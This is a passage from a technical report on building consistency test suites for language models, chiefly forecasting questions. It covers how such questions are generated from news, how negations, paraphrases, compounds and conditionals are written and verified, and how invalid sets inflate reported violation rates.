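Some articles contradicted each other. For example, one reported that Joe Biden was confirming his candidacy for president and a later one that he was withdrawing, so questions written from the two would have had opposite answers. Paleka and colleagues used a program to find the names of people, places and organisations in each article, and compared articles by the ratio of shared names to unique ones. When two articles were similar enough, they dropped the older one. This may also drop an article about a different event involving the same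 people, but articles are easy to replace.

GPT-4o then judged whether each article was clear and specific enough to support yes/no questions, and wrote rough questions with answers. The researchers prompted it to write as if the date were 1 October 2023, so that the wording wouldn't reveal later events. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet phrased questions better but sometimes invented details. They added a step that rejected faulty questions and reworded the rest to make them less specific, followed by a check that the article answered each question. Only about a quarter of the rough questions passed, so producing 1,000 final questions at this rate takes around 4,600 articles.

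### Why the entities need swapping

Newspapers mostly report things that happened. For example, they report that schools are closing in Nevada, but rarely that schools in Washington are staying open. The answer to questions written from articles therefore tends to be yes, and a forecaster can score well just by favoring yes. This imbalance would also weaken the consistency test, because a model that always answers yes passes eight of the ten checks.

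Paleka and colleagues reduced the problem by *reference class spanning*. GPT-4o changed one or two elements of a question, such as the company or place, but kept the theme and the date. For example, a question about whether Tesla would complete a large software upgrade in China became one about Ford in the United States. The method turned 221 questions into 4,763, or about 22 for each original.

The swaps don't always make sense. One original question asks whether India will report a successful winter season for wheat and rapeseed. The Turkish version replaces rapeseed with hazelnuts and the Iranian version replaces it with pistachios, but both nuts grow on trees and aren't winter crops. A forecaster might guess no simply because the question is odd.

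Paleka, who led the original study, later wrote with Goel and colleagues that swapping is an incomplete fix, because a swapped question can keep excessive detail from the original that hints at the answer. They tested for such hints by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to predict outcomes from the questions alone. The model could not have had information about what happened. It still got more than 80% right on yes/no questions that Dai, Teehan and Ren had generated from news, where guessing would get 50%, although their dataset also contained altered questions with the opposite outcome. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, it got 55% and 59%. Anyone who writes questions from past news can run this test with little computing power, and a high score means that the wording gives the answers away.

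### Finding outcomes automatically

No article answers a swapped question, so Paleka and colleagues used a language model with internet access, from the search company Perplexity, to look for the outcomes. They discarded a question if the model couldn't find an answer or if its answer contradicted the source article. This removed 2,095 questions (44%), leaving 2,621 in the final dataset.

The reported error rate is under 5% on questions from forecasting sites, and about half of the disagreements came from contradictory information online. The rate for swapped questions could be higher, because many of them are about things that didn't happen and that nobody reported. Bosse and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. Their agents got the outcome wrong, because finding no search results about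 an addition doesn't show that none took place. Under the instructions in *CruxBench* (2026), a question stays unresolved whenever the evidence is indirect or conflicting, or the criteria are ambiguous.

A consistency score doesn't require known outcomes, but a builder needs them to find out whether more consistent models are also more accurate. Paleka and colleagues used 1,000 of the news questions to test this, and measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes (1 for yes, 0 for no). They preferred it to the logarithmic score because some recorded outcomes were probably wrong. A wrong outcome can add at most 1 to the sum of squared differences, but the logarithmic penalty for a confident forecast has no upper limit.

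Paleka, Goel and colleagues work out how much this matters in a simple case. Suppose that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a share $\eta$ of the outcomes is recorded wrongly at random. A forecaster who knows every true probability then gets the best expected logarithmic score by raising all forecasts below

$$t^* = \frac{2\eta}{1+2\eta}$$

to $t^*$, and lowering all those above $1-t^*$ to $1-t^*$. With 5% of outcomes wrong, $t^*$ is about 0.09, so the score would reward a forecaster for never going below 9% or above 91%.

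### Newer question-writing systems

Newer systems work on a larger scale, and their builders have measured the quality of the questions more directly.

| Work | Starting texts | Draft questions | Questions kept | Quality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues, news route | 1,019 | 832 | 221 before swapping | Under 5% of outcomes wrong |
| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* | 248,321 | 744,963 | 52,183 | A model given the source article answered 95% correctly |
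| Bosse and colleagues | 2,500 | 14,073 | 1,499 | 3 of 100 questions had no valid answer; 4 of 100 outcomes wrong |

The quality checks measure different things, so only the outcome errors in the first and last rows are roughly comparable, and these are about the same. Bosse and colleagues come closest to measuring whether the questions are sound. Their agents searched the web while writing, because without a search they asked about events that had already been rescheduled and cited sources that didn't exist. Separate agents then rated each question on quality, clarity and whether another agent could find the outcome, and a question had to get the top rating on all three.

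An expert forecaster who checked 100 of the surviving questions found three that had no valid answer. In two of these, the source named in the question didn't publish the necessary data. Bosse and colleagues estimate the overall rate of such questions at 3.9%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. But the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the sample is too small to show that the generated questions are better. Outside experts who rated 149 of the questions were stricter, accepting about 75%, calling 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejecting 8% as ambiguous or flawed.

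Bosse and colleagues also avoided the lean towards yes, without swapping anything. They wrote their questions in autumn 2025 about events later that year, so no article could have reported the outcomes. Only 29% resolved yes, close to the 30% on Metaculus. They had to wait about three months for the outcomes, but a builder who only wants consistency scores can use such questions immediately. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) avoids the wait by choosing a past date and generating questions for it, rather than starting from articles that report what happened.

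*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* instead uses questions whose answer is a name or place, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine. These don't lean towards yes, but they can leak in a different way, by containing the answer. Over 40% of the questions selected for the dataset did so, even though the prompt forbade it. Rewriting fixed or removed about 90% of these, and a simple text search caught the rest. Paraphrase checks work on such questions directly, but a builder has to turn them into yes/no questions before using the probability checks.

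*FutureSim* (2026) adds two filters to this method. The first removes questions that models can confidently answer from old information. The second removes questions that models still get wrong with full access to the web after the event, since the recorded answer may be wrong. This filter could also remove questions that are merely hard, so a builder should check some of the questions it removes.

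### Questions about settled facts

For factual suites, a builder can take base questions from an existing benchmark, as both Cho and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues did. This saves work and supplies an answer key, but the tested model may have memorised the questions and answers.

Memorisation does less damage to a consistency test than to an ordinary benchmark. Paleka and colleagues point out that accidental training on their 2028 questions wouldn't automatically invalidate a consistency score, because the questions come without outcomes to learn. Questions from a factual benchmark do have answers to learn, but a contradiction is still an error even if the model memorised one of the answers. Passes become less informative, however, because a model that is consistent on familiar questions may not be consistent about facts it knows less well.

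New questions reduce this problem. It is usually better to write them about older facts, using reference documents, and to check that a second model can answer them from the same documents. Questions about recent events work less well because a model without internet access doesn't know what happened after its training ended and has to guess. Supplying an article with the question avoids this, but then the question mainly tests reading. Using the new questions alongside benchmark questions also gives a rough test for memorisation. If the model contradicts itself much more often on the new questions, and they are no harder than the benchmark questions, the benchmark questions are probably making it look more consistent than it is.

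## Writing the related questions with a model

Once a builder has base questions, the generator has to turn them into question sets. In the pipeline of Paleka and colleagues, GPT-4o writes the title and body of every new question, and ordinary code works out the rest, such as the date. The question about a Russian Moon mission, which they generated from a topic tag, shows where the writing can go wrong. Its title asks whether Russia will launch a crewed mission to the Moon before 2030, and its body contains four rules:

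- The astronauts must land on the Moon and return safely before 1 January 2030.
- Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, or another authoritative agency must recognise the mission.
- A joint mission counts if Russian astronauts are in the crew that lands.
- If the facts are still unclear at the resolution date, the answer is no, unless an official statement confirms the mission.

### Negation

A negation must resolve yes exactly when the base question resolves no. The title is easy to negate: "Will Russia fail to complete a crewed mission to the Moon before 2030?" The body is harder because its last rule resolves unclear cases to no. If the generator copies that rule into the negation, both questions resolve no when the facts are unclear.

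Suppose a careful forecaster gives 0.01 to a confirmed success and 0.05 to an unclear outcome. If the negation copies the rule that an unclear outcome means no, its correct probability is 0.94, so the two answers sum to 0.95. That would count as a violation even with the tolerance that Paleka and colleagues allow. The generator has to reverse the default, so that an unclear outcome means yes for the negation. Many forecasting questions have a default like this, including the one about India's winter crops, where insufficient data means no.

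Another mistake is to write an opposite question that can be answered no when the original question is also answered no. "Will Russia cancel its crewed Moon programme before 2030?" is not the negation, because the programme could be late without being cancelled.

The same gap can appear in larger sets. For *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the negation of each base question and at least two "siblings", which together with the base question should cover every possible outcome exactly once. If the base question is about a Russian landing before 2030, the siblings "between 2030 and 2034" and "in 2035 or later" aren't enough, because Russia may never land anyone. The average squared difference between the sum of the forecasts and the required total of 1 was 0.224 for these larger sets and 0.047 for negations. Adding up more forecasts adds more error, and the researchers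 validated their sets. But a missing outcome would also increase the error, so a builder who sees this pattern should check the siblings before concluding that the forecaster is inconsistent.

### Paraphrase

A paraphrase must get the same answer as the base question in every case. "Will Russian astronauts land on the Moon and return safely by the end of 2029?" is a good title for a paraphrase if the question's body stays the same. "Will Russia send people to the Moon by 2030?" could get a different answer, because a flight around the Moon might count and "by 2030" might include 2030 itself.

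*Hallucination-R1* (2026) gives human annotators a strict standard that also works as an instruction to the generator. A paraphrase may not add, remove or change any key entity, relation or condition, or alter what the question is asking for. Most of a forecasting question's conditions are in its body, so the safest way to meet this standard is to reword the title and leave the body nearly untouched. But then the tested model reads almost the same text twice, which makes the check easy to pass.

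Test builders can ask the model for more varied questions and measure how much they vary. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases, with hints to change the sentence structure or tone. They discarded a paraphrase if the words it shared with the original made up 80% or more of the shorter text.

Related questions can be made more varied without introducing more errors. *SPENCE* (2026) paraphrased questions that a model has to translate into database queries, and ranked the paraphrases by how much their grammatical structure differed from the original. People judged more than 85% of 300 pairs equivalent, and they accepted the most heavily restructured paraphrases about as often as the least. The sample was small, but it suggests that reordering clauses usually preserves a question's meaning.

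### Consequence

A consequence must resolve yes whenever the base question does. The generator can write one by loosening a single condition and keeping the rest precise. Changing "Russia" to "any country" gives "Will any country land astronauts on the Moon and return them safely before 2030?" The United States did this in 1969, so the body must restrict the question to missions after its creation date. Otherwise, a forecaster could reasonably answer with a probability of 1, and the check would pass whatever it predicted for Russia.

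A common mistake is to make the question vaguer instead of broader. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, the base question defines an epidemic of meningococcal disease as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people over two weeks. The faulty consequence defines an epidemic as a disease that infects "a large number of people" in a short time. A forecaster might take that to mean far more than 15 per 100,000 and reasonably give the consequence a lower probability than the base question. Lowering the threshold to 10 per 100,000 fixes the problem.

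A consequence can also depend on a hidden assumption. In another of their examples, the base question asks whether at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050, and the supposed consequence is that Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. This follows only if the world has at least 6 billion people. Paleka and colleagues reject such sets, which is right in principle, but the harm a hidden assumption does depends on how likely it is to be false. The world already has about 8 billion people, so a forecaster who gave the base event a higher probability than its supposed consequence would almost certainly be making a mistake.

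Some questions have no useful consequence. The generator could report this instead of inventing one, and a later step removed the set.

### "Both" and "either"

Compound questions need a second base question. Suppose it asks whether China will land astronauts on the Moon before 2029. The conjunction is then "Will both of the following occur: (a) Russia completes a crewed mission to the Moon before 2030, and (b) China lands astronauts on the Moon before 2029?" An easy mistake is to shorten this to "Will Russia and China both land astronauts on the Moon before 2030?", which gives China an extra year. A forecaster could then correctly give the conjunction a higher probability than the question about China, and the check would report a violation. The mistake is easier to make because the code gives the compound question the later of the two dates.

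Paleka and colleagues print their full prompt for "or" questions and say they used similar prompts for the other checks. Most of the instructions prevent a specific kind of error.

| Instruction to the generator | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Use "Will either of the following occur: (a) … (b) …?" if there is any chance of confusion | "Will Russia land people on the Moon or will China?" sounds like a choice between the two |
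| Keep every relevant detail from both bodies | The tested model answers the compound question without seeing the base questions, so it can't recover a lost rule |
| Write a title that makes sense without the body | A title like "Is the following true?" asks nothing by itself |
| If a base question is already a compound, number the parts at each level | In "A and B or C", it is unclear which parts belong together |
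| If a base question is one option from a multiple-choice question, treat it as a question about that option | "Which of these countries will legalize human cloning by 2030? (Japan)" is really a yes/no question about Japan |

The generator may also use a shorter wording when the two questions allow it, for example with "both" or "respectively".

The recommended title is still ambiguous, because some people take "either" to exclude both. If two independent events each have a probability of 0.8, the chance of at least one is 0.96, but the chance of exactly one is only 0.32. A forecaster who answered 0.32 would fail the "or" check, which requires an answer at least as high as the probability of each event. Adding a sentence to the body to say that the answer is also yes if both events happen would prevent this.

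Paleka and colleagues chose not to simply list the two original questions and name the operation, partly because that format is unnatural. They also had in mind future suites in which a capable language model would judge whether a group of forecasts makes sense together, and the questions might not be connected by simple logical operations. This second reason matters little to someone who scores answers with formulas. If the generator is weak, listing the parts is safer, because code can copy the criteria word for word. Asking a sample of questions in both formats would show whether the format affects the answers.

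### Conditionals

A conditional question asks whether one event will happen if another does, such as "Given that China lands astronauts on the Moon before 2029, will Russia complete a crewed mission to the Moon before 2030?" Suppose China's landing has a probability of 0.4, and Russia's mission has a probability of 0.1 if China lands. The right answer is 0.1.

If the generator writes "Will China land astronauts on the Moon before 2029 and Russia complete a crewed mission before 2030?", it has written a conjunction, and the right answer is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If it writes "Will a Chinese landing lead Russia to complete a crewed mission?", it has written a causal claim, whereas a conditional doesn't imply that one event causes the other. The right answer to the causal question is at most 0.04, and is lower if Russia might have gone anyway.

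Even with the right title, the body can turn the question into something else, depending on what it says about a failed condition.

| What happens | Proper conditional | If the body says a failed condition means no | If the body says a failed condition means yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China lands, Russia completes its mission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China lands, Russia doesn't complete its mission | No | No | No |
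| China doesn't land | Void | No | Yes |
| Right probability | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

If the third row is "no", the question is the conjunction again. This mistake is easy to make because many base questions end with a rule that everything else counts as a no. If that row is "yes", the answer is mostly the probability that China doesn't land.

Paleka and colleagues give a conditional question a third possible outcome, "None", for cases where the condition fails. A forecast then earns a score of zero on that question, whatever it was. This works like a bet that the bookmaker refunds. Suppose that a bet costs $c$, pays 1 if both events happen, and returns $c$ if the condition fails. At a fair price, the cost equals the expected return:

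$$c = P(\text{both}) + c\,(1 - P(\text{condition}))$$

Solving for $c$ gives $P(\text{both}) / P(\text{condition})$, or 0.04 / 0.4 = 0.1, which is the conditional probability. Refunding the bet therefore makes the conditional probability the right answer.

The expected-evidence check also needs a version in which the condition fails. The two conditions must together cover every case, so the default has to be reversed here too. Base questions that are already conditional are best left out of these checks because, as Paleka and colleagues note, a form like "$P$ given ($Q$ given $R$)" has no basis in probability theory. Their "or" prompt includes a suggested wording for joining two conditional questions, but no rule for cases where only one condition fails.

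### Choosing pairs that belong together

Two base questions picked at random usually make an absurd pair. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question about the future value of SpaceX on the condition that rice production in Sri Lanka rises by 40%. The question is logically valid, but nobody would ask it, and a model's answer may not reflect how it normally forecasts.

They therefore had a model rate 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each check. Rating every possible pair would have taken far more calls. The model first suggested why someone might be interested in the combination, then scored it from 0 for a nonsensical pair to 10 for one that could appear on a forecasting site. In the prompt's examples, a Trump victory in 2024 and US growth above 3.5% in 2025 belong together because one could affect the other, but a Trump victory and a new deadlift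 record don't.

Relevance also makes the checks harder to pass by accident. If two events have nothing to do with each other, a model can ignore the condition and still give the right conditional probability. But a pair can also be too closely related. "The Democrats win" and "the Republicans win" can't both happen, and any competent model will give that a probability of zero. A builder should remove pairs in which one event implies or excludes the other.

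A ranking also guarantees only that the chosen pairs are better than the rest, so some may still be poor. One printed set, described earlier, includes a question about the space industry's revenue depending on who wins the House of Representatives, though the two are only weakly related.

Paleka and colleagues also tried having GPT-4o write the second question to fit the first. Given a source question, the model wrote new ones about alternative outcomes, consequences and prerequisites. This produces relevant pairs without having to rate thousands of candidates, and it gives each source question its own consistency score. But consequences and prerequisites are too close to the source question. For example, if Russia's mission requires a new rocket, then "the mission succeeds and the rocket flies" means the same as "the mission succeeds".

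### Negating factual questions

Factual questions usually have no dates or resolution criteria for the model to get wrong. The main difficulty is that many have no natural negation. For *NegVQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about images, GPT-4o classified 7,379 of 9,018 questions as possible to negate. It excluded instructions such as "Find the value of x."

Each question came with two answer choices, so negating the question made the wrong choice the right one. For example, "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" Without the choices, a negated question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" would have many right answers. In a manual check of 100 negated questions, 97 were correct, though a sample of that size is compatible with an error rate from about 1% to 9%.

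Yoon and colleagues, who used grammatical rules instead of a model, also had to leave questions out. From one source they dropped all questions that ask for a count and kept only questions with exactly one answer. Negating a count question produces nonsense, such as "How many brothers does Ann not have?"

An older approach turns facts into sentences with a blank. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes LAMA-Neg, a 2020 dataset by Kassner and Schütze in which "Einstein was born in …" becomes "Einstein was not born in …". Any word except the original answer counts as right. This makes scoring easy, but a model could pass by filling the blank with nonsense.

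People can also write the first questions themselves and have a model add more in the same pattern. For *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), researchers used a fixed template to write 81 pairs of positive and negative questions, with negative ones such as "What is an animal that is not an amphibian?" They then showed GPT-4 these examples and had it write more. Unlike the question about Spain, these are questions a person would ask.

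*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) takes its negations from FOLIO, a dataset of logic problems that supplies a negation with each conclusion, rather than generating them, because automatic edits can produce double negatives or leave it unclear which part of the sentence "not" applies to. The tested model has to say whether some premises entail a conclusion and, separately, whether they entail its negation. If the premises leave the matter open, the right answer to both questions is no, so a test that required the answers to differ would mark correct answers as inconsistent. Only two yeses are a contradiction, provided that the premises don't contradict each other.

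### A large paraphrase study

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks five times. This produced about 265,000 paraphrases, the largest model-written set in this report. They left the answer choices and their order unchanged, and tested 34 models on the paraphrased questions.

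The generator refused very few questions, and explicit language caused most of the refusals. The paper reports 31 refusals among 53,966 questions, which is about 0.06% (the percentage it prints is far too small). The count is also doubtful, because the figures for the individual benchmarks add up to 52,966 questions and only 13 refusals. The 31 may be 13 with its digits swapped. Either way, refusals are not a practical problem for ordinary benchmark questions.

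The short prompt told the model to preserve the meaning, avoid negations, keep questions as questions, and complete sentence fragments "in a natural way". The last instruction is risky for HellaSwag, which supplied more than a quarter of the questions, because its task is to choose the right continuation of a text. If the model completes an unfinished sentence, it may supply part of the continuation, or the answer choices may no longer fit.

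On average across the models, about 15% to 30% of questions received at least two different answers over the six wordings. Some of this variation may come from faulty paraphrases rather than inconsistent models, and Lunardi and colleagues tested for that only indirectly. They point out that the number of different answers rose as they added paraphrases, but that number could not have fallen, and faulty paraphrases would also raise it. Average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, which suggests that the fifth was no worse than the first, but both could contain the same share of errors. They plan to check paraphrases manually in later work.

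Even a small error rate matters because each question has five paraphrases. If 3% of paraphrases changed the meaning, and these errors were independent, 14% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. A faulty paraphrase doesn't always change the answer, particularly when the choices are fixed, but some of the reported inconsistency could come from the generator.

Studies with stricter filters suggest that much of the effect is real. Faghih and colleagues used two automatic checks on meaning, and human annotators agreed with them on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset. In the worst case, a model still gave conflicting answers in 47% of the paraphrase sets. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports similar agreement for its rewordings, 96.9% to 98.0% on 1,072 pairs. So a few percent of paraphrases may be faulty even after filtering, and test suites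 with many paraphrases per question should allow for that.

### Models, templates and rules

A builder doesn't have to use a model for every relation. The alternatives are cheaper and often safer, but they work on fewer questions.

| Method | Validity | Variety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes a number or the spacing | Guaranteed if the rule is right | Very low | Almost nothing |
| A fixed frame, such as "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" | High for clear yes/no statements | Low | Almost nothing |
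| Grammatical rules insert "not" | A model judge rejected 17% of pairs in the study by Yoon and colleagues | Low | Little for writing, but a check for each question |
| A model rewrites the question | 97 of 100 negations correct in *NegVQA*; more than 85% of paraphrases in *SPENCE* | High | At least one model call per question, plus checks |

The percentages come from different tasks and judges, so they don't show that models negate questions better than rules do. GPT-4o also chose which questions to negate in *NegVQA*, which removed some of the hard ones.

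A fixed frame negates a statement without changing its wording, so "not" can't end up in the wrong place. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* uses three such frames, which replace "correct" with "incorrect", "true" with "false" or "valid" with "invalid". These frames only work on statements, so they can't directly negate a question like "Who wrote this book?"

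Even the simplest edits can reveal real errors. In an example from *LLMORPH*, GPT-4o had to answer a question about glaciers using only a short passage. It correctly answered "unknown", but answered "cirque" after a program added random spaces to the text. This edit needed no language model and clearly didn't change the question's meaning. LLMORPH uses a language model, by default the one being tested, for paraphrases and other complex edits.

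Combining a model with a simple rule often works better than using either alone. For *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrased mathematical problems, and a program checked that each paraphrase contained exactly the same numbers as the original. If it didn't, the model tried again. This check works well for mathematics but less well for forecasts. It would reject "by the end of 2029" as a paraphrase of "before 2030", although the two mean the same. It would also accept the change from "at least 100 deaths" to "no less than 100 casualties" that Fluri and colleagues missed, because the number is still 100.

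Model calls are cheap enough that their cost is rarely the deciding factor. Paleka and colleagues calculated the cost of taking a single question, writing one set of related questions for each of their ten checks, and forecasting all the answers. Their formula gives 28 model calls for writing and 21 for forecasting, and they estimated that all 49 would cost about 2 cents with GPT-4o-mini. Checking the sets by hand would cost far more.

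It therefore makes sense to use code for whatever it can do reliably, even within a single question. For the Moon mission, code could copy the rules about landing, recognition and joint crews unchanged into the negated question, under the heading "a successful mission means". The model would then only have to write the new title and one sentence saying that the answer is no if a successful mission takes place and yes otherwise, including in unclear cases.

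## Checking that the stated relation really holds

Even when code copies most of a question, the generator writes the words that make the relation true or false, so each finished set needs a check. Paleka and colleagues checked each set with a separate call to GPT-4o, the same model that wrote the sets.

### The verifier for "consequence"

Paleka and colleagues print the verification prompt for the consequence relation. The model receives two propositions, $P$ and $Q$, and must judge whether $Q$ will always be true if $P$ is. The prompt includes seven worked examples, each with short reasoning before the verdict, and lists four reasons to reject a set.

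| Reason to reject | Example | Effect of keeping the set |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ follows only with an extra assumption | Half the world's people live in Asia; Asia has at least 3 billion residents | False alarms if the assumption might fail |
| $P$ and $Q$ are equivalent | It is daytime; the sun has risen and not yet set | No unfair violations, but the set only repeats the paraphrase check |
| $Q$ only makes a definition vaguer | An epidemic infects "a large number of people" instead of 15 per 100,000 | False alarms if the forecaster takes the vague version to be stricter |
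| The generator reported that it found no consequence | An error message in place of $Q$ | The tested model has no question to answer |

One of the examples treats $P$ as implying $Q$, when in fact $Q$ implies $P$. $P$ asks whether there will be a crewed mission to Mars or a new Starship launch in 2025, and $Q$ asks only about the Mars mission. SpaceX launches Starships regularly and no one has ever flown to Mars, so a careful forecaster would have put $P$ close to 1 and $Q$ close to 0. Those forecasts are consistent, but the reversed test would count them as nearly the largest violation possible.

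The equivalence rule has a different purpose from the others. If $P$ and $Q$ mean the same thing, their correct probabilities are equal, so the condition that $P$ is no more probable than $Q$ is still valid. But because there is no gap between the two probabilities, random variation alone will put $P$ above $Q$ about half the time.

The rule against extra assumptions is stricter than it needs to be, because the possible harm has a limit. For correct probabilities,

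$$f(P)-f(Q)\;\le\;\Pr(P\text{ and not }Q)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{the assumption fails})$$

In the Asia example, if the chance of a world population below 6 billion is 1 in 1,000, a correct forecaster's answers can violate the condition by at most 0.001, which is negligible at ordinary probabilities. A builder with too few sets could keep this one. The risk is that the verifier then has to decide which assumptions are safe.

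The prompt is inconsistent about this. Its first example gives "A computer is connected to the internet" as a valid consequence of "A computer can receive emails". But a computer can receive emails over an office network that has no internet connection, so this example needs an extra assumption too. The prompt therefore contains one accepted assumption and one rejected assumption, with no explanation of the difference.

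Paleka and colleagues report no error rate for the sets that passed the verifier. Their error rate of under 5% is for the recorded outcomes of base questions and doesn't measure whether the relations hold.

### What invalid sets do to a violation rate

Suppose that a share $e$ of the sets is invalid. Let $v$ be the tested model's violation rate on valid sets, and $u$ its rate of apparent violations on invalid ones. The observed rate is

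$$r=(1-e)\,v+e\,u$$

and the share of reported violations that are false alarms is $eu/r$. With $e=10\%$, $v=5\%$ and $u=60\%$, the observed rate is 4.5% + 6% = 10.5%. False alarms make up 6 of those 10.5 points, or 57%. A suite in which nine sets out of ten are valid can therefore produce mostly false reports.

The problem gets worse as models improve, because $v$ falls while the invalid sets stay in the suite. In the next table, $e$ stays at 10% and $u$ at 60%.

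| Real violation rate $v$ | Observed rate $r$ | False alarms among reported violations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.0% | 12% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 25% |
| 10% | 15.0% | 40% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 57% |
| 2% | 7.8% | 77% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 87% |

Invalid sets also make models look more alike. In the table, a model with a real rate of 10% is ten times as inconsistent as one with a real rate of 1%, but their observed rates differ only by a factor of 2.2. The difference between the two rates shrinks only from 9 points to 8.1, because subtracting one rate from the other cancels the false alarms. This supports Terragni's recommendation to run the same suite whenever the model or prompt changes and watch whether the violation rate moves.

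The false alarms cancel only if $u$ is the same for both models, which it may not be. Consider a faulty paraphrase that changes "deaths" to "casualties". A weaker model may give both versions the same probability and pass, while a stronger one correctly gives them different probabilities and fails. Suppose the weaker model has $v=5\%$ and $u=40\%$, and the stronger one has $v=2\%$ and $u=90\%$. With $e=10\%$, their observed rates are 8.5% and 10.8%, so the stronger model gets the worse score.

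The formula also gives a rough limit on errors in the long-term suite of Paleka and colleagues, which asks about events up to 2028. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, violated 7% of the consequence sets and at least 23% of the sets for every other relation. Even if all the consequence violations were false alarms, $eu$ would be only 7%, so $e$ would be at most about 12% if $u$ was 60%. But $u$ may be lower, because many invalid sets satisfy an inequality by luck. If $u$ was 30%, $e$ could be as high as 23%. GPT-4o also wrote and checked these sets, so it may have misread some of them in the same way each time, which would lower $u$ further.

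A builder who knows $e$ and $u$ can correct the observed rate:

$$v=\frac{r-eu}{1-e}$$

However, the correction is sensitive to $e$. An observed rate of 10.5% corrects to 7.9% if $e$ is 5%, to 5% if $e$ is 10%, and to 1.8% if $e$ is 15%. Removing invalid sets is therefore better than correcting for them.

### A large study with little verification

Cho and colleagues did only preliminary checks on the model that rewrote their questions, so their study gives an idea of how common false alarms are without a proper verifier. Their catalogue contains 191 relations covering 24 language tasks. Most require two answers to match, and the next most common requirement is that they differ. A few involve more logic. In fake-news detection, for instance, if a tester splits a false text into parts, at least one part must be false.

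They implemented 36 of the relations for four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two people or things in a text are connected. They drew 1,000 random inputs for each task. They used code or existing tools to rewrite the inputs for 15 of the relations, and Hermes 2 for the other 21. They report 561,267 tests in the text, but their tables add up to 549,548. The average violation rate is 18% with either total.

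Models differed much less than tasks and relations did.

| Results for | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, Llama 3, Hermes 2 | 14%, 18%, 21% |
| Questions about a passage | 12% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 17% |
| Sentiment | 25% |
| Relation between two people or things | 32% |
| Individual relations | 0% to 80% |

A violation rate means little by itself, as the relations with the lowest and highest rates show. Under one relation, if sentence A implies B and B implies C, the model must not answer that A contradicts C. The models almost never violated this relation, but it excludes only one of three possible answers. The relation with the 80% rate swaps two people or things in a one-way relationship, such as "father of", and requires the model to name the opposite relationship.

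Cho and colleagues explain that 80% in two ways. In their introduction, they list the relation among those with many violations and few false alarms. Later, they suggest the rate is probably high because a text can support several correct answers, which their comparison method treats as errors. Their hand check included at most nine violations of this relation, too few to decide between the two explanations.

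Three of the researchers divided up a sample of violations and checked them by hand. The sample had three violations from each combination of model, task and relation. The total is 937 in the introduction and in Terragni's later column, but 967 in the results section. In the introduction, the true positive rate is also mislabelled with the abbreviation for false positives. The results section clearly gives the true positive rate as 62%, so the other 38% were false alarms.

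The share of false alarms caused by poor answer comparison varied by task. In the passage task, 31% of false alarms arose because the comparison method didn't recognise that two replies both meant "unknown". In the relation task, 24% came from pairs of different but correct answers, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles II's relation to Charles I. The sentence task had no such false alarms because it allows only three answers, which a program can compare exactly.

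Cho and colleagues conclude that their false-alarm rate is comparable to those in the 15 earlier studies they list, which range from 0% to 57%. But in 11 of the 15, even the highest reported rate was below 38%, so "comparable" understates the difference. Part of the difference may come from their sampling, which gave the weakest relations as much weight as the best.

### Why running the test again doesn't help

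Repeating each failed test and keeping only the violations that recur would have done little to separate real errors from false alarms in a study by Cho and colleagues. They reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times with the same questions, and 28% failed in all ten runs. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the real errors and 23% of the false alarms recurred every time.

Keeping only the violations that recurred in all ten runs would therefore have lowered the share of real errors in the hand-checked sample from 62% to about 60% and discarded nearly four-fifths of the real errors.

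The two rates are close by coincidence, because some kinds of false alarm recur much more often than others. When the rewriting was faulty, 46% of the false alarms recurred in all ten runs. The question stays faulty in every run, so a model that reads it correctly will keep giving the "inconsistent" answer. When the comparison was faulty, only 0% to 11% recurred in all ten runs, depending on the type of fault, because the model often worded its next answer differently and the comparison then succeeded.

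Most false alarms in a forecasting suite come from flawed questions, and these false alarms are the most likely to recur when the tests are rerun. Reruns help measure how much a model's answers vary, but the builder has to read the questions to check whether they are valid.

### What filtering did for a paraphrase suite

Faghih and colleagues filtered their questions much more carefully. In their July 2026 study, they had GPT-4.1-mini judge its own paraphrases in a separate step. They prompted it to answer only YES or NO on whether the two questions ask the same thing, carry the same assumptions and could replace each other in the same context.

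The second filter was an *entailment classifier*, a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. To pass, the two questions had to follow from each other, with a score of at least 0.75 in both directions. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that failed either filter. Five people then judged 1,252 pairs.

| Source of the questions | Pairs checked | Agreement with people |
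|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 232 | 98.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 460 | 96.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 180 | 94.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 380 | 92.4% |

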